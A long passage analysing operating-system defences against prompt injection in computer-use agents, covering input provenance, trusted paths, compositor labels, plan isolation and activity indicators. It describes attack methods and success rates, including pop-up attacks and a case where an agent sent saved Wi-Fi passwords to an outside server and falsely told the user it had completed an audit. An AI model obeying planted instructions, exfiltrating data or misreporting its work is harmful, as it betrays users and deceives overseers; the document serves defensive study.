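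A program that steals passwords attacks the first direction, because it has to draw a convincing fake dialog. An agent can defeat the second direction using the real dialog, because it has permission to click and clicking "Allow" may look like the next step towards finishing the form. To prevent this, the system needs a way to authenticate input as coming from a real user with a hardware device, as *Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, 2016) describes.

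### How each system marks synthetic events

On X11, the server flags every event that a program sends with `SendEvent`, and according to the programmers' reference page *XSendEvent*, the sender cannot override this flag. But agents normally use XTEST, whose events do not carry the flag.

XTEST events can still be traced by the device they come from, because the server generates them from built-in virtual devices with names like "Virtual core XTEST pointer". *X input drivers* (2010) explains that the server processes each event twice, first for the individual device and then for the combined pointer or keyboard that device is attached to. Only programs that use the X Input Extension can see the individual device. Programs that use the older core protocol, as nearly all did in 2010, see only the combined one, so they can't tell an agent's click from a click of the mouse.

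On Windows, a program can check where an input message came from more directly, by calling the function described in Microsoft's *GetCurrentInputMessageSource*. Microsoft's *INPUT_MESSAGE_ORIGIN_ID* lists the possible sources as hardware, an application, the system, or unidentified. Programs that monitor all keyboard input through a low-level hook get similar information from flags described in Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)*. One flag marks injected events, and another marks those injected from a lower integrity level. Microsoft's *MSLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* describes the same two flags for mouse input.

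However, Windows also labels input as "hardware" when a program with UI Access injects it. If an agent had UI Access, its clicks would get the same label as the employee's.

On macOS, an event can have a source, and Apple lists three states a source can use. One reflects the hardware devices, one reflects everything that posts events to the login session, and one is private. The program that creates the event chooses the state and can later replace the source with Apple's *setSource(_:)*, so the source is weak evidence that a person was involved. Events also have fields for the source's process ID and for up to 64 bits of the program's own data, according to JNAerator's *Interface CoreGraphicsLibrary.CGEventField*, a listing generated from Apple's code. A harness could label its events in the data field, but an event without a label could still come from an agent.

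On Wayland, libei's emulated events reach the compositor through virtual devices on a separate connection, but applications can't tell them from physical input.

| Route | Mark | Can an application rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| X11, `SendEvent` | A flag that the server sets | Yes, but agents rarely use this route |
| X11, XTEST | A named virtual device | Only if it uses the X Input Extension |
| Windows, `SendInput` | An "injected" label | Yes, unless the agent has UI Access |
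| macOS, posted events | Details of the event's source | No, because the sending program chooses the source |
| Wayland, libei | A separate connection | No, only the compositor can |

All of these marks apply to input events. If a harness triggers a button's press action through the accessibility interface, there may be no click event to mark.

### Trusted paths that already exist

A secure attention sequence is a key combination that the operating system handles itself, such as Ctrl+Alt+Del on Windows. It protects the user from a program showing a fake login screen, because the system takes over when the user presses the keys. This works only if the user remembers to press them.

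When a program requests full rights, Windows by default shows the prompt on a separate screen, called the secure desktop, where an ordinary harness can neither draw a fake prompt nor click "Yes". Microsoft documents a policy, off by default, that lets programs with UI Access turn off the secure desktop for prompts shown to standard users. It mainly serves Windows Remote Assistance, which lets a helper see and control someone's PC. With the policy on, a prompt can appear on the same desktop as the agent. Microsoft warns that this increases the risk of a malicious program intercepting data from the prompt.

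A system can also leave the dialog on the ordinary desktop and ignore synthetic clicks on it, much as Hutterer suggested for password prompts on Wayland. Onarlioglu and colleagues implemented such a prompt for X11. It checked for physical input, and other programs could not forge it. They left it out of their main design because people often ignore prompts or turn them off.

### EROS: tracing each paste to the user

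When a program requests the clipboard's contents, an X11 server can't determine whether the user did anything to authorize a paste. *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) describes a window system designed to fix this for the research operating system EROS. It lets two applications communicate through the display server only if it can trace the exchange to a user action.

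The display server can easily recognize a paste requested with a keyboard shortcut, because it has a table of keys, such as Ctrl+V, that authorize one. Mouse clicks are harder, because the server has no information about which part of a window is the "Paste" button. The application therefore marks the button with an invisible window. When the user clicks there, the click passes through to the application and the server records an authorization. The pointer has a special shape over the marked area, and the server blocks the paste unless that shape has been visible for a minimum time. This prevents an application from gaining authorization by moving the area under the pointer just before a click.

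To help the user recognize a trusted program, such as a password prompt, the server covers all other windows with a translucent red layer while that program is active. It also marks a reserved band at the bottom of the screen. On EROS, only logins, password prompts and passphrase prompts for cryptographic keys need this protection. A program could imitate the "Save As" dialog, for example, but the imitation would have no access to the user's files.

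The implementation had fewer than 4,500 lines of code, whereas the earlier Trusted X project had aimed for 30,000. This makes it much easier to meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyze. The only usability test involved a four-year-old making a drawing, and Shapiro and colleagues call it inconclusive.

In the mailing-list message *Re* (2005), Shapiro argued that users must not have the authority to create a trusted-path window, because the damage could extend beyond their own accounts. Under this rule, an agent that inherited all of its user's authority still could not create one.

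### Permission buttons drawn by the system

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) builds permission into buttons that people would press anyway. An application that needs a photo includes a camera button drawn by the system. When the user clicks it, the system takes one photo and gives it to the application, without a separate prompt. Other buttons can grant access for a session, on a schedule or permanently.

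The application can adjust the button only within fixed limits, such as a choice of colors or sizes, and can't alter its pixels directly. The button works only when it is fully visible and has been in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an application can't capture a click by placing the button under the pointer just as the user clicks. The system accepts input from physical devices and does not let any application generate input for another.

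Roesner and colleagues built the design into ServiceOS, a research operating system, and evaluated it in several ways:

- They collected known security flaws in two browsers and picked out those that involved access to the user's devices, data or settings. The design would have eliminated 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox.
- They examined 100 popular Android apps and concluded that only five needed permanent access to anything. The others could work with access tied to a user's action or a schedule.
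- They surveyed 139 people about the clipboard. More than 40% wrongly believed that applications could read it only when the user pasted.
- They asked another 186 people about location, the camera and text messages. On average, most thought an app should not have access before the user pressed the relevant button.

These results support tying permission to an action, but they come from browsers and phones, where people do their own clicking.

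### Overhaul: two seconds after a physical click

Applications have to be modified to use Roesner and colleagues' buttons. Onarlioglu and colleagues wanted to protect existing Linux programs without changing them. Their system, Overhaul, normally lets a program use the camera, microphone, clipboard or other programs' screen contents only within two seconds of physical input to that program. A screenshot works like this:

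1. The user clicks in a program. The X server checks that the click came from hardware. XTEST events have no flag, so Onarlioglu and colleagues modified the server to tag each event with the driver or extension that generated it.
2. The server tells the Linux kernel which process received the click and when.
3. The program requests a screenshot, and the server asks the kernel whether to allow it.
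4. If less than two seconds have passed, the program gets the screenshot. An alert appears at the top of the screen with a picture the user has chosen, which helps the user recognize a fake alert.

A limit of less than one second sometimes blocked legitimate programs. A program also inherits the time of the last click from the program that started it or sent it a message, so a screenshot tool still works when the user opens it from a launcher.

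Overhaul added less than 3% to the running time in every benchmark. It did not break any of the 58 conferencing, recording and screenshot programs tested, except that delayed screenshots did not work. One of the researchers ran test spyware on two of their own computers for 21 days, only one of them protected by Overhaul. The spyware collected bank details, emails and passwords from the unprotected computer and nothing from the protected one.

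In one study, all 46 computer science students found Skype no harder to use than usual. When a hidden program then tried to use the camera, 24 students stopped to report the alert, 16 mentioned it when asked afterwards, and 6 did not notice it.

### Which assumptions an agent breaks

All three designs treat physical input as a sign of what the user wants. Onarlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that some software, such as testing tools, has good reasons to generate input, but they don't trust any software-generated input. That would include input that a computer-use agent generates at the user's request.

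If the system treated an agent's input as the user's, the protection would no longer work, because the agent could press the camera button or authorize a paste with Ctrl+V itself. EROS keeps the two apart by default, because its display server receives hardware input and application requests through separate interfaces. An agent's input would pass as the user's only if someone connected the agent to the hardware interface.

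If the system did not count the agent's input as consent, the agent could do very little. Suppose an employee using Overhaul types a request to an agent and presses Enter. The harness then has two seconds to take its first screenshot. In Xu's measurements, the next action always came at least 3.18 seconds after a screenshot, so the permission would expire before the agent's first click, and its second screenshot would fail unless the employee typed something else to the harness. This protects the employee's privacy, but anyone who wanted to use the agent would have to exempt it from the rule.

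Two seconds can also be too long, because the same press of Enter would let the harness read the clipboard, which might contain a password. Physical input shows that somebody was at the keyboard and which program they were using, but not which of the program's later actions they wanted. An agent may not have chosen those actions yet when the user presses Enter.

Roesner and colleagues' camera button ties the user's click more closely to the resulting action, since one click takes one photo. No single button has such a clear meaning for a task like "fill in my expenses".

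### Approving an agent's action by hand

A more practical design would require the user's own physical click only for consequential actions. The agent could fill in the expense form, for example, but the employee would have to confirm before the agent could submit the claim. The confirmation dialog would ignore synthetic input, so the agent could not answer it.

Existing agents have parts of this. Anthropic puts Claude Code's app approval prompts in the terminal and leaves the terminal out of screenshots so that prompts there can't feed back into the model. Claude Code warns users before they approve access to System Settings but does not block the app. A user could therefore let Claude operate the app where macOS displays its permissions, and only macOS or Claude itself could then prevent Claude from changing them. *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) describes Morae, a research agent that stops when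 it recognizes that the user might want to make a choice. This is useful for preferences, but it depends on the agent recognizing the choice, which is unreliable if hidden instructions are influencing the agent.

An operating system would have trouble deciding which clicks need confirmation, because the coordinates of a click, such as (520, 280), don't show that it will submit a claim. The accessibility tree might include the button's label, "Submit", but a malicious web page can give its buttons any label. The harness could describe the action, but if it had misread the screen, the employee would approve an inaccurate description.

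The expense program has better information. On Windows, it could check the input label and require a hardware click on its own "Submit" button. But each developer would have to add this check and also handle press requests from the accessibility interface. If people were instead asked to approve every click, they would soon do so without reading.

### People whose own input is synthetic

A rule that accepts only physical input would exclude people who control a computer by voice, eye movement or an on-screen keyboard. Windows partly avoids this by labelling input from UI Access programs as hardware, so the label means that the input came from either a device or trusted software. This works for established assistive products but not for home-made ones, and it also gives the hardware label to input from any agent that gets UI Access.

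Roesner and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the system itself recognizes a spoken command such as "Take a picture" and treats it as permission, so the user doesn't need another program to click for them. However, the system would have to check who was speaking, and Jang and colleagues found that some voice assistants didn't do this.

Someone using remote desktop software has a real mouse, but it is connected to a different computer. In Windows Remote Assistance, the helper's session pauses when a request for full rights appears on the secure desktop. The person receiving help can tick a box that lets the helper answer such requests, but they must first respond to one on the secure desktop themselves. An employee with a standard account can't do this because they don't have the necessary administrator password. Even if a system treated remote clicks as physical, it could not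 tell whether a person or an agent was using the other computer.

Bigham's HIDAgent appears to a computer as an ordinary keyboard and mouse, so even input from hardware does not prove that a person is present. HIDAgent also has uses in accessibility.

### Stop keys

A stop control can be less strict about where its input comes from, because a false stop usually wastes only some time, whereas a false approval might give away the employee's files. The system can accept a stop request from a voice command, an on-screen keyboard or a remote session, but it has to ensure that the agent can't intercept or disable the control.

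In Claude Code, the user can press Esc in any application to stop the current action and bring back hidden windows. Claude Code shows a notification about the key the first time Claude uses the computer in each turn. It also keeps the key press from reaching the application underneath. Anthropic says this prevents prompt injection from using Esc to dismiss dialogs.

Claude Code implements this stop key itself, so the key may not work if the software freezes or an attacker modifies it. According to Apple's documentation, macOS may also suppress input from local hardware for an interval after a program posts an event. A stop key that relies on ordinary keyboard input might therefore not work while the agent is sending input.

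The operating system could provide a more dependable control. Roesner and colleagues suggest using a secure attention sequence to open a panel where the user can see and withdraw permissions. On Wayland, the compositor can already pause an agent's virtual keyboard and pointer, but this wouldn't stop requests the agent makes through the accessibility interface. The agent may also have sent an email before the employee reaches for the key.

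## Knowing where on-screen content came from

If an invoice contains a stranger's instruction to email a document, an agent may mistake it for the user's request and send the document. A confirmation that only the user can give might stop the email, but only after the agent has misread the instruction. Provenance, a record of which program, site or person produced each piece of content, might help the agent avoid that mistake.

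A screenshot doesn't record where its contents came from. The compositor combines the windows into one image, so a system dialog, an expense form, an advertisement and a chat message all become pixels in the same grid. People tell them apart by appearance and position, and models learn to do much the same in training, but anyone who controls part of the screen can copy the appearance of something else. The accessibility tree does list each control under the application that owns it, though it doesn't normally record who wrote an email or a web comment.

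### How agents responded to pop-ups in 2024

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) tested agents on screens partly controlled by an attacker. They added pop-ups to what the agents saw during 50 easy OSWorld tasks and 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web use. The text on each pop-up referred to the user's task and included a request to click. Clicking had no effect, so the study measured only whether the agents clicked.

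Across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agents clicked on the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one was present. Their task success rate fell by 47%. Those models are long out of date, but Zhang and colleagues also varied the pop-ups and the warnings, and some of the results bear directly on labelling. These are the figures for GPT-4 Turbo working from screenshots on OSWorld:

| Variation | Steps in which the agent clicked on the pop-up |
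|---|---|
| Standard pop-up | 93.3% |
| Same pop-up with no text | 2.4% |
| Attacker has to guess the user's task | 53.9% |
| Button reads "ADVERTISEMENT" instead of "OK" | 66.5% |
| Developer tells the agent to ignore pop-ups | 95.9% |
| Developer also tells it to ignore instructions to click | 52.0% |

The agent almost never clicked on an empty box, so the text misled it. The word "ADVERTISEMENT" was an accurate provenance label inside the picture, but the agent still clicked in two thirds of the steps. Instructing it to ignore pop-ups didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents could not distinguish a pop-up from anything else on the screen, in which case the agents could not have followed the instruction.

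A low click rate per step can also add up to a high rate per task. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the warning at every step and reworded the pop-ups to get around it, the agent clicked a pop-up in 10.4% of steps but at least once in 44% of tasks. The agents' written reasoning was not a dependable warning sign, because in some cases the agent described the correct next step and then clicked the location given in the pop-up.

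### What tests of newer models found

Models have become much more resistant since then. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) cites results from Anthropic's own browser tests, in which the attacker gets several tries at each scenario. Attacks succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% with its successor, Sonnet 4.6.

Saban ran separate tests on eight mock websites. The agents received screenshots and the accessibility tree. Saban wrote the attacks by hand, following descriptions in earlier papers. None of 140 attacks on multi-step tasks worked against Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

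In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) invited the public to attack 13 models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts across tool use, coding and computer use. In the computer-use scenarios, they controlled part of a web interface, such as a sidebar or an advertisement. They could see the conversation so far and the exact action they had to make the agent take, which real attackers usually can't. But an attack normally counted only if the agent's final message also gave the user no hint of it. Of the computer-use attempts, 3.13% succeeded.

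In the third test, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 ordinary tasks on a simulated Windows 11 desktop, with hostile instructions planted in files, tool outputs and images. The agents could use the graphical interface or type commands. Every agent faced the same hostile instructions, which an automated attacker had refined against an older model.

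| Test | Agent | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, web interfaces | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, web interfaces | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.2% |
| Saban, mock websites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 0 of 140 |
| Chen and colleagues, Windows | OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 | 2.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, Windows | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, Windows | OpenAI's agent software with GPT-5.4 | 10.6% |

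These rates depend heavily on the attacks. GPT-5.4 resisted all of Saban's attacks on multi-step browser tasks, but attacks against it succeeded 10.6% of the time on DTap's Windows desktop and 12.6% in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents in general. Saban thinks text found by automated search would work better than handwritten text, and that models have mainly learned to resist attacks in the browser. When the same two models worked as coding agents, some handwritten attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 runs and against GPT-5.4 in 79 of 100.

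DTap's result also needs careful interpretation because many of its attacks reached the agent as text from a file or a tool. With GPT-5.2, instructions that appeared only in images succeeded in 1% of tasks, compared with 28% for text alone and 35% for both. The paper elsewhere gives an overall rate of 13% for the same agent, so the gap between images and text is more informative than the rates themselves. Instructions in images can still do damage. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened a meeting slide with an instruction in its footer, sent the computer's saved Wi-Fi passwords to an outside server, and told the user that it had completed an audit. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents need "image-content provenance checks".

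Developers report further progress. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests, instructions hidden in content that GPT-5.6 models processed succeeded on average 2.94% to 3.77% of the time, depending on the model, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the 3.77% rate. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the public competition.

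A low success rate for known attacks doesn't show how well a model will resist an attacker who adapts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks from Gray Swan's human testers now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. It also cites earlier work in which researchers broke twelve defenses by letting a model rewrite the attacks, which raised success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%.

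Small rates also add up. If each hostile screen had a 1% chance of misleading an agent, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one of 100 such screens would succeed is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A model that resists a text once will often resist it again, so real attempts aren't independent. But an agent that reads email all day gives strangers many attempts.

### The case for labels from the compositor

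An operating system has information about the screen that a screenshot leaves out. The argument for using it goes like this:

1. The compositor has a record of which window supplied each part of the picture, because it put the picture together.
2. The system can connect each window to a process, and often to an identified app.
3. The compositor can send this information alongside the picture, over a channel that apps cannot alter.
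4. The harness can therefore trust a label such as "system dialog" or "chat program" on a region of the screenshot, whatever the pixels look like.

The first premise is sound apart from small complications. For example, a translucent window mixes its colors with those of the window behind it, so some pixels have two sources.

The second holds better on macOS than on Linux or Windows, which can't always identify a program. The system's own dialogs are the easiest case, because the system doesn't need to identify another developer's program.

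Existing interfaces partly support the third premise, because ScreenCaptureKit and PipeWire already describe the windows or streams they provide. In a screenshot of the whole desktop, the labels would also have to match the moment of capture. Otherwise, the label for a window that had just moved would be in the window's old position. Newton's prototype already times its accessibility updates to match the picture.

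If the premises hold, the harness could recognize a real approval dialog and leave it to the employee, even if the model mistook it for part of the form. An imitation of that dialog drawn by a web page would still have the browser's label. The harness could also remove the chat from a screenshot before sending it to the model.

### One window, many authors

These labels could stop prompt injection only if everything in a window had the same author, which isn't true of many of the programs agents use most. Even a trustworthy mail program displays messages from anyone who has the user's address, and a trustworthy browser displays advertisements and reader comments along with the page itself. The invoice viewer displays whatever the supplier wrote. In each case the compositor has only one window, and its label is correct but doesn't identify who wrote the content.

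In Saban's smaller test of attacks in images, agents attempted the harmful action in 1 of 30 runs when the attack was a pop-up over the page, and in 5 of 20 when it was text within the page's content. The samples are small, and login pages stopped most of the attempts from going further. Still, the attack that looked like ordinary content worked more often, and a compositor would have labelled both attacks "browser". Limiting the agent to particular windows wouldn't help either, because the agent needs the window that contains the attack.

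The browser could provide finer labels. It tracks which site each frame of a page came from, so it could separate many advertisements from the article around them. A stranger's comment would be harder to separate because it comes from the same site as the article. The site would have to mark the comment, and a mail program would have to label each message with its sender and mark any text quoted from someone else.

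Each of these steps relies on more software. A compositor can reliably report the boundary of a window, but it depends on the browser to report what is inside, and the browser may depend on the site. In Anderson's terms, the application becomes part of the mechanism that has to be tamper-proof and small enough to examine, which is a problem because modern browsers are large.

An accurate label also doesn't settle whether the agent should do what the text says. The employee may have asked it to follow the instructions in a supplier's email, such as which reference number to use, but the same email could contain a request the employee would refuse. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions related to the agent's task so that an agent could not reject them just for being off topic.

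### Window labels made for people

Desktop systems have labelled windows by source before, but the labels were meant for people. The military workstations built on X11 displayed a classification on each window. Qubes OS, a desktop system, isolates programs by running them in separate virtual machines, called qubes. The user assigns each qube a color, and a trusted part of the system draws that color around the qube's windows. A program can draw anything inside its window but can't change the border. Qubes normally prevents programs from taking over the full screen, because they could then draw a fake desktop with fake borders.

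Nitpicker, a display server that Norman Feske and Christian Helmuth presented in 2005, places a text label on a visible part of each window, so the label stays visible when another window covers the title. The server had about 1,500 lines of code, fewer than half as many as EROS's window system, so it was easier to examine.

These labels work because a person can combine them with other knowledge. Someone who uses a red qube for random websites knows that a bank's login page shouldn't have a red border. A model doesn't know this unless the harness tells it. The model may also be unable to make out the border, because shrinking a screenshot can blur a thin colored line.

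A hostile page could also imitate the label by including a picture of a window with a green border. A person would probably notice that the picture was inside a window with a red border, but a model processing an enlarged part of the screenshot might miss this. Sending the label as data separate from the image would be safer, for example as a list of screen regions and the program that owns each one.

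The model could still ignore that list. Saban tried four sets of developer instructions, including one that called all page content untrusted and one that encouraged the agent to follow notices on the page. No attack succeeded under any of them, so the resistance must have come mostly from training, and the test couldn't show whether the warning helped. A harness that refuses to click in a region labelled "system dialog" doesn't depend on how the model treats the label.

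### Planning before looking at the screen

Another approach is to keep the model that chooses the actions from seeing the screen at all. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied this to computer use by adapting CaMeL, a design for agents that call tools. Their version uses a planner, which receives the user's request, and a separate perception model, which looks at the screen. For the expense task, it would work roughly as follows:

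1. The planner writes a complete program before either model looks at the screen. The program has branches for situations it might meet, such as a login page in front of the form.
2. As the program runs, it asks the perception model to describe the current screen.
3. Another model call compares the description with a condition in the program, such as "the expense form is open", and returns true or false.
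4. An interpreter follows the matching branch. If the branch includes a click, the perception model supplies the coordinates.

Suppose the invoice contains an instruction for any AI system to open the password manager. The perception model may read that instruction, but the program has no step for doing so, and the perception model can't add one. Foerster and colleagues call this control flow integrity, meaning that only actions the planner wrote can run. The protection doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack.

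The planner has to anticipate many situations, and roughly half of a typical plan never runs. Its programs averaged 213 lines, with about 41 calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and five calls for tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Some tasks don't fit the design at all, because their steps are in the untrusted content. For example, an employee who asks an agent to work through a to-do list in a shared document wants it to take instructions from the screen.

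Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld. In the headline results, large models kept up to 57% of their performance and small ones improved by up to 19%, but a task counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded.

| Agent | Tasks | Solved without isolation | Solved with isolation, first attempt | Solved with isolation, any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model | All 339 with automatic checks | 60 | 51 | 77 (three attempts) |
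| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The 109 it solved without isolation | 109 | 31 | 62 (five attempts) |

On the first attempt, the small agent did slightly worse than before, and Claude kept 28% of its successes. Counting the best of several attempts assumes that someone can pick out the successful plan. On a real desktop, a failed first attempt might already have submitted the wrong claim. Better planners should narrow the gap, though. When Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks, the best solved 12, and weaker ones often left out branches they needed.

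The design also has a privacy benefit. Because the planner never receives a screenshot, a company could run the planner on a server and the perception model on the employee's computer, so a private chat on the screen would not have to leave the machine.

### Attacks that remain, and what labels would add

An attacker who can't add a step to the plan may still influence which step runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, many plans include a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent may click an advertisement that looks like one. The agent then ends up on the attacker's website even though it followed its plan correctly.

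Researchers tested two defenses. One compared the screenshot with the web page's underlying structure, and the other asked an independent model to check the result. Attacks got past both. The structural check worked when the page marked a banner as an advertisement, but failed when the banner could replace that marking. A provenance label has the same weakness if the content it describes can change it. The independent model either missed attacks or flagged harmless pages, depending on how broadly it searched.

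A compositor's label would not distinguish the advertisement from a real cookie notice, since both are in the browser window. A label from the browser might distinguish them if the advertisement came from another site and could not rewrite the label. The compositor's window labels would be more useful for preventing confusion between programs. If the plan called for a click in the expense form but the perception model returned a point in the chat, the harness could check the window label at that point and refuse to click.

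Information-flow control extends this idea from regions of the screen to whatever an agent produces from them. Each piece of data has a label, and a result inherits labels from everything that went into it. For trust, the rule is:

trust of the result = lowest trust among the inputs

A result is as secret as its most secret input. A policy can then block actions such as sending anything derived from the password manager to a website.

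Screenshots make this difficult. If one image contains both the expense form and a stranger's invoice, the rule treats every action based on that image as untrusted. Blocking all these actions would stop the task, and allowing them all would give no protection. Labeling each region separately would help, because the harness could then look for the amount field only in the form. But the total has to come from the invoice, so the agent must still be able to type some untrusted data into the form.

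CaMeL and Fides, a related design that uses information-flow control, originally included policies on where data could go. Foerster and colleagues left these policies out of their computer-use version. A policy can check the recipient when an agent calls a "send email" tool, but a click has only coordinates. A window label would show that the click lands in the expense program, but not what the button does.

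A label also would not show whether the invoice is accurate. If the supplier has inflated the total, the perception model reads the false figure and the plan enters it in the form, as the employee asked. The employee still has to check the invoice, even if every label is correct, including the one that identifies the supplier as the source of the amount.

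## Showing the user that an agent is watching or acting

An employee who has to check an agent's work needs to know when the agent is working and what it has done. An operating system can provide a consent prompt before access, an indicator during access and a record afterwards.

| Sign | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Consent prompt | Access that the user refuses | Misuse of access that the user has allowed |
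| Indicator | Whatever the agent has not yet done when the user notices and stops it | Anything that happens before the user reacts |
| Record | A repeat, if the user reads it and withdraws permission | The harm it records |

In the expense task, the employee answers the prompt before the agent has opened the invoice, so the employee can't take account of an instruction hidden there. An indicator, by contrast, is on while the agent is working. In Xu's measurements, several seconds passed between a screenshot and the next action, which may be long enough for someone who is watching to press a stop key. But a harness can run a batch of actions without that pause, and the employee may be reading something else. With a record, the employee might learn on Thursday that the agent sent an email on Monday, too late to recall it.

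### Signs of capture and signs of control

A user might want separate signs for screen reading and injected input. On Windows, a yellow border appears around what programs capture through the newer interface, but programs that use the older ones can capture the screen without it. The border also doesn't show when an agent is clicking or typing. Windows labels most injected input, but the label is for programs to check and doesn't appear on the screen.

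On GNOME and KDE, the compositor produces the video for a portal session and receives input events from libei on a separate connection. It therefore has the information to show one indicator while an agent can view the screen and another while it can send input. Neither indicator would cover an agent that reads a chat and presses buttons through AT-SPI, because those requests don't go through the compositor.

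Apple is testing an indicator in the macOS 27.3 beta, a blue pill in the menu bar. According to Apple's announcement, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *System & App Protection Override*, it appears when one app controls another using System & App Protection Override, the new permission for automation software.

Whether the pill appears depends on which permission the controlling app has, so it is not quite a sign of injected input. Apple's description doesn't mention the separate Accessibility permission, although Tsai notes that its settings text still includes the phrase "control apps as if they were you". An app with that permission might therefore press buttons without the pill appearing.

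Viticci reports that the same beta keeps a list in the menu bar of apps that have Full Disk Access. The list shows which apps have permission, not which are using it, so an app on the list may have been idle for weeks. The Full Disk Access settings also omit Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, which has comparable access to files but doesn't go through the same dialogs. Viticci has some sympathy for critics who find this convenient for Apple.

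Testers complained about the pill-shaped indicator almost immediately. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, reports that several couldn't find a way to dismiss it. One wanted to hide it for apps they had already approved, such as window managers. John Gruber, who writes about Apple products, made a stronger objection after a week of use. The indicator was always on for every automation tool, so he expected to miss an app that misused its access.

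If a window manager keeps the pill lit all day, the pill is a poor indicator of agent activity. It doesn't change when an agent starts work, so the employee has to open it or read it closely to find out. A hidden setting also turns the pill off from Terminal. If an ordinary command can change that setting, an agent with terminal access could presumably change it too, and the indicator would fail Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof.

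### Three tests for an indicator

A user can rely on an indicator if the operating system draws it, no app can cover or imitate it, and it is on whenever access occurs and off otherwise. Indicators drawn by the agent's own software fail the first condition. For example, Claude Code's notification about the Esc key is useful, but it may not appear if an attacker has modified the harness.

**Full-screen apps** can break the second condition. A program that takes over the whole display can hide the menu bar and draw an ordinary-looking one with no pill in it. Someone trying to deceive the user gains much more from a convincing picture of a desktop where nothing is happening than from a fake "agent active" sign. EROS's reserved band and Qubes's limit on full-screen programs both guard against this. On Apple's newest MacBook Pros, the indicator appears in the Dynamic Island, a status area at the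 top of the screen. If apps can't draw there, a full-screen program couldn't cover the indicator. Gruber finds it even more distracting in that position.

When **several agents run at once**, an indicator that names only the agent's app isn't specific enough. Codex can run agents in parallel on a Mac, so a single Codex indicator would look the same whether one agent was filling in the expense form or a second was also reading the mailbox. The employee would learn more if the indicator also named the app being controlled. If a developer starts a harness from Terminal, the indicator might name Terminal instead of the harness, because macOS attributes the harness's permissions to Terminal.

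An indicator doesn't help **a user who is away**. When Codex works on a locked Mac, the employee is absent and Codex covers every display. If an agent runs in its own Windows session, an indicator inside that session goes unseen even when the employee is at the computer, because it's on a desktop they aren't watching. A consent prompt still protects an absent user, but only by delaying the task until they return.

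### Do people notice?

Most of the students who tested Overhaul noticed its alert about a hidden program using the camera, but that camera use was unexpected. An agent's indicator stays on throughout a task the user has requested, so the user has to notice when the agent does the wrong thing.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that push users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising the agent. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page. The interface showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other, so participants already had to divide their attention, and an indicator in the menu bar would give them a third place to look.

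People can also watch an agent carefully and still approve bad work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) recorded where 36 participants looked, what they did and what they reported during programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct results, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes introduced a silent defect. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it. All the participants knew they were working with an agent, so a light showing that it was active would not have helped.

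Experience may change what people expect to notice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected users' accounts of agents going wrong, including cases where an agent exceeded its authority or misdescribed what it had done. In a separate user study, people who had experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable than people who thought it was plausible but had never experienced it. These ratings don't establish which group would catch more failures. None of the three studies reports how often people notice something like Apple's pill, because they looked at how people judge an agent's work.

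### The macOS screen-recording reminders

Reminders are a compromise between a prompt and an indicator. After the user gives permission, the system asks from time to time whether to keep allowing access. Apple tried this in 2024 with macOS 15 (Sequoia), for apps that capture the screen without using the system's window picker.

| Version | How often macOS asked |
|---|---|
| Early August 2024 betas | Every week, and after each restart |
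| Mid-August beta, and the September release | Every month |
| 15.1, expected on October 28, 2024 | Less often for apps the user regularly used |

MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024) attributes the change from weekly to monthly prompts to user feedback. Nick Heer of the blog Pixel Envy had thought Apple might remove the reminder before release, but Heer's *MacOS Sequoia Shipped With the Annoying Screen Recording Permissions Dialog* (2024) reports that it shipped with its awkward wording intact. The alert had two buttons, "Allow for one month" and "Open System Settings", with no option to allow access permanently. The University of Michigan's *New Alerts in MacOS Sequoia Regarding Screensharing or Finding a Local Device* warned staff and students that apps couldn't share the screen if they declined permission.

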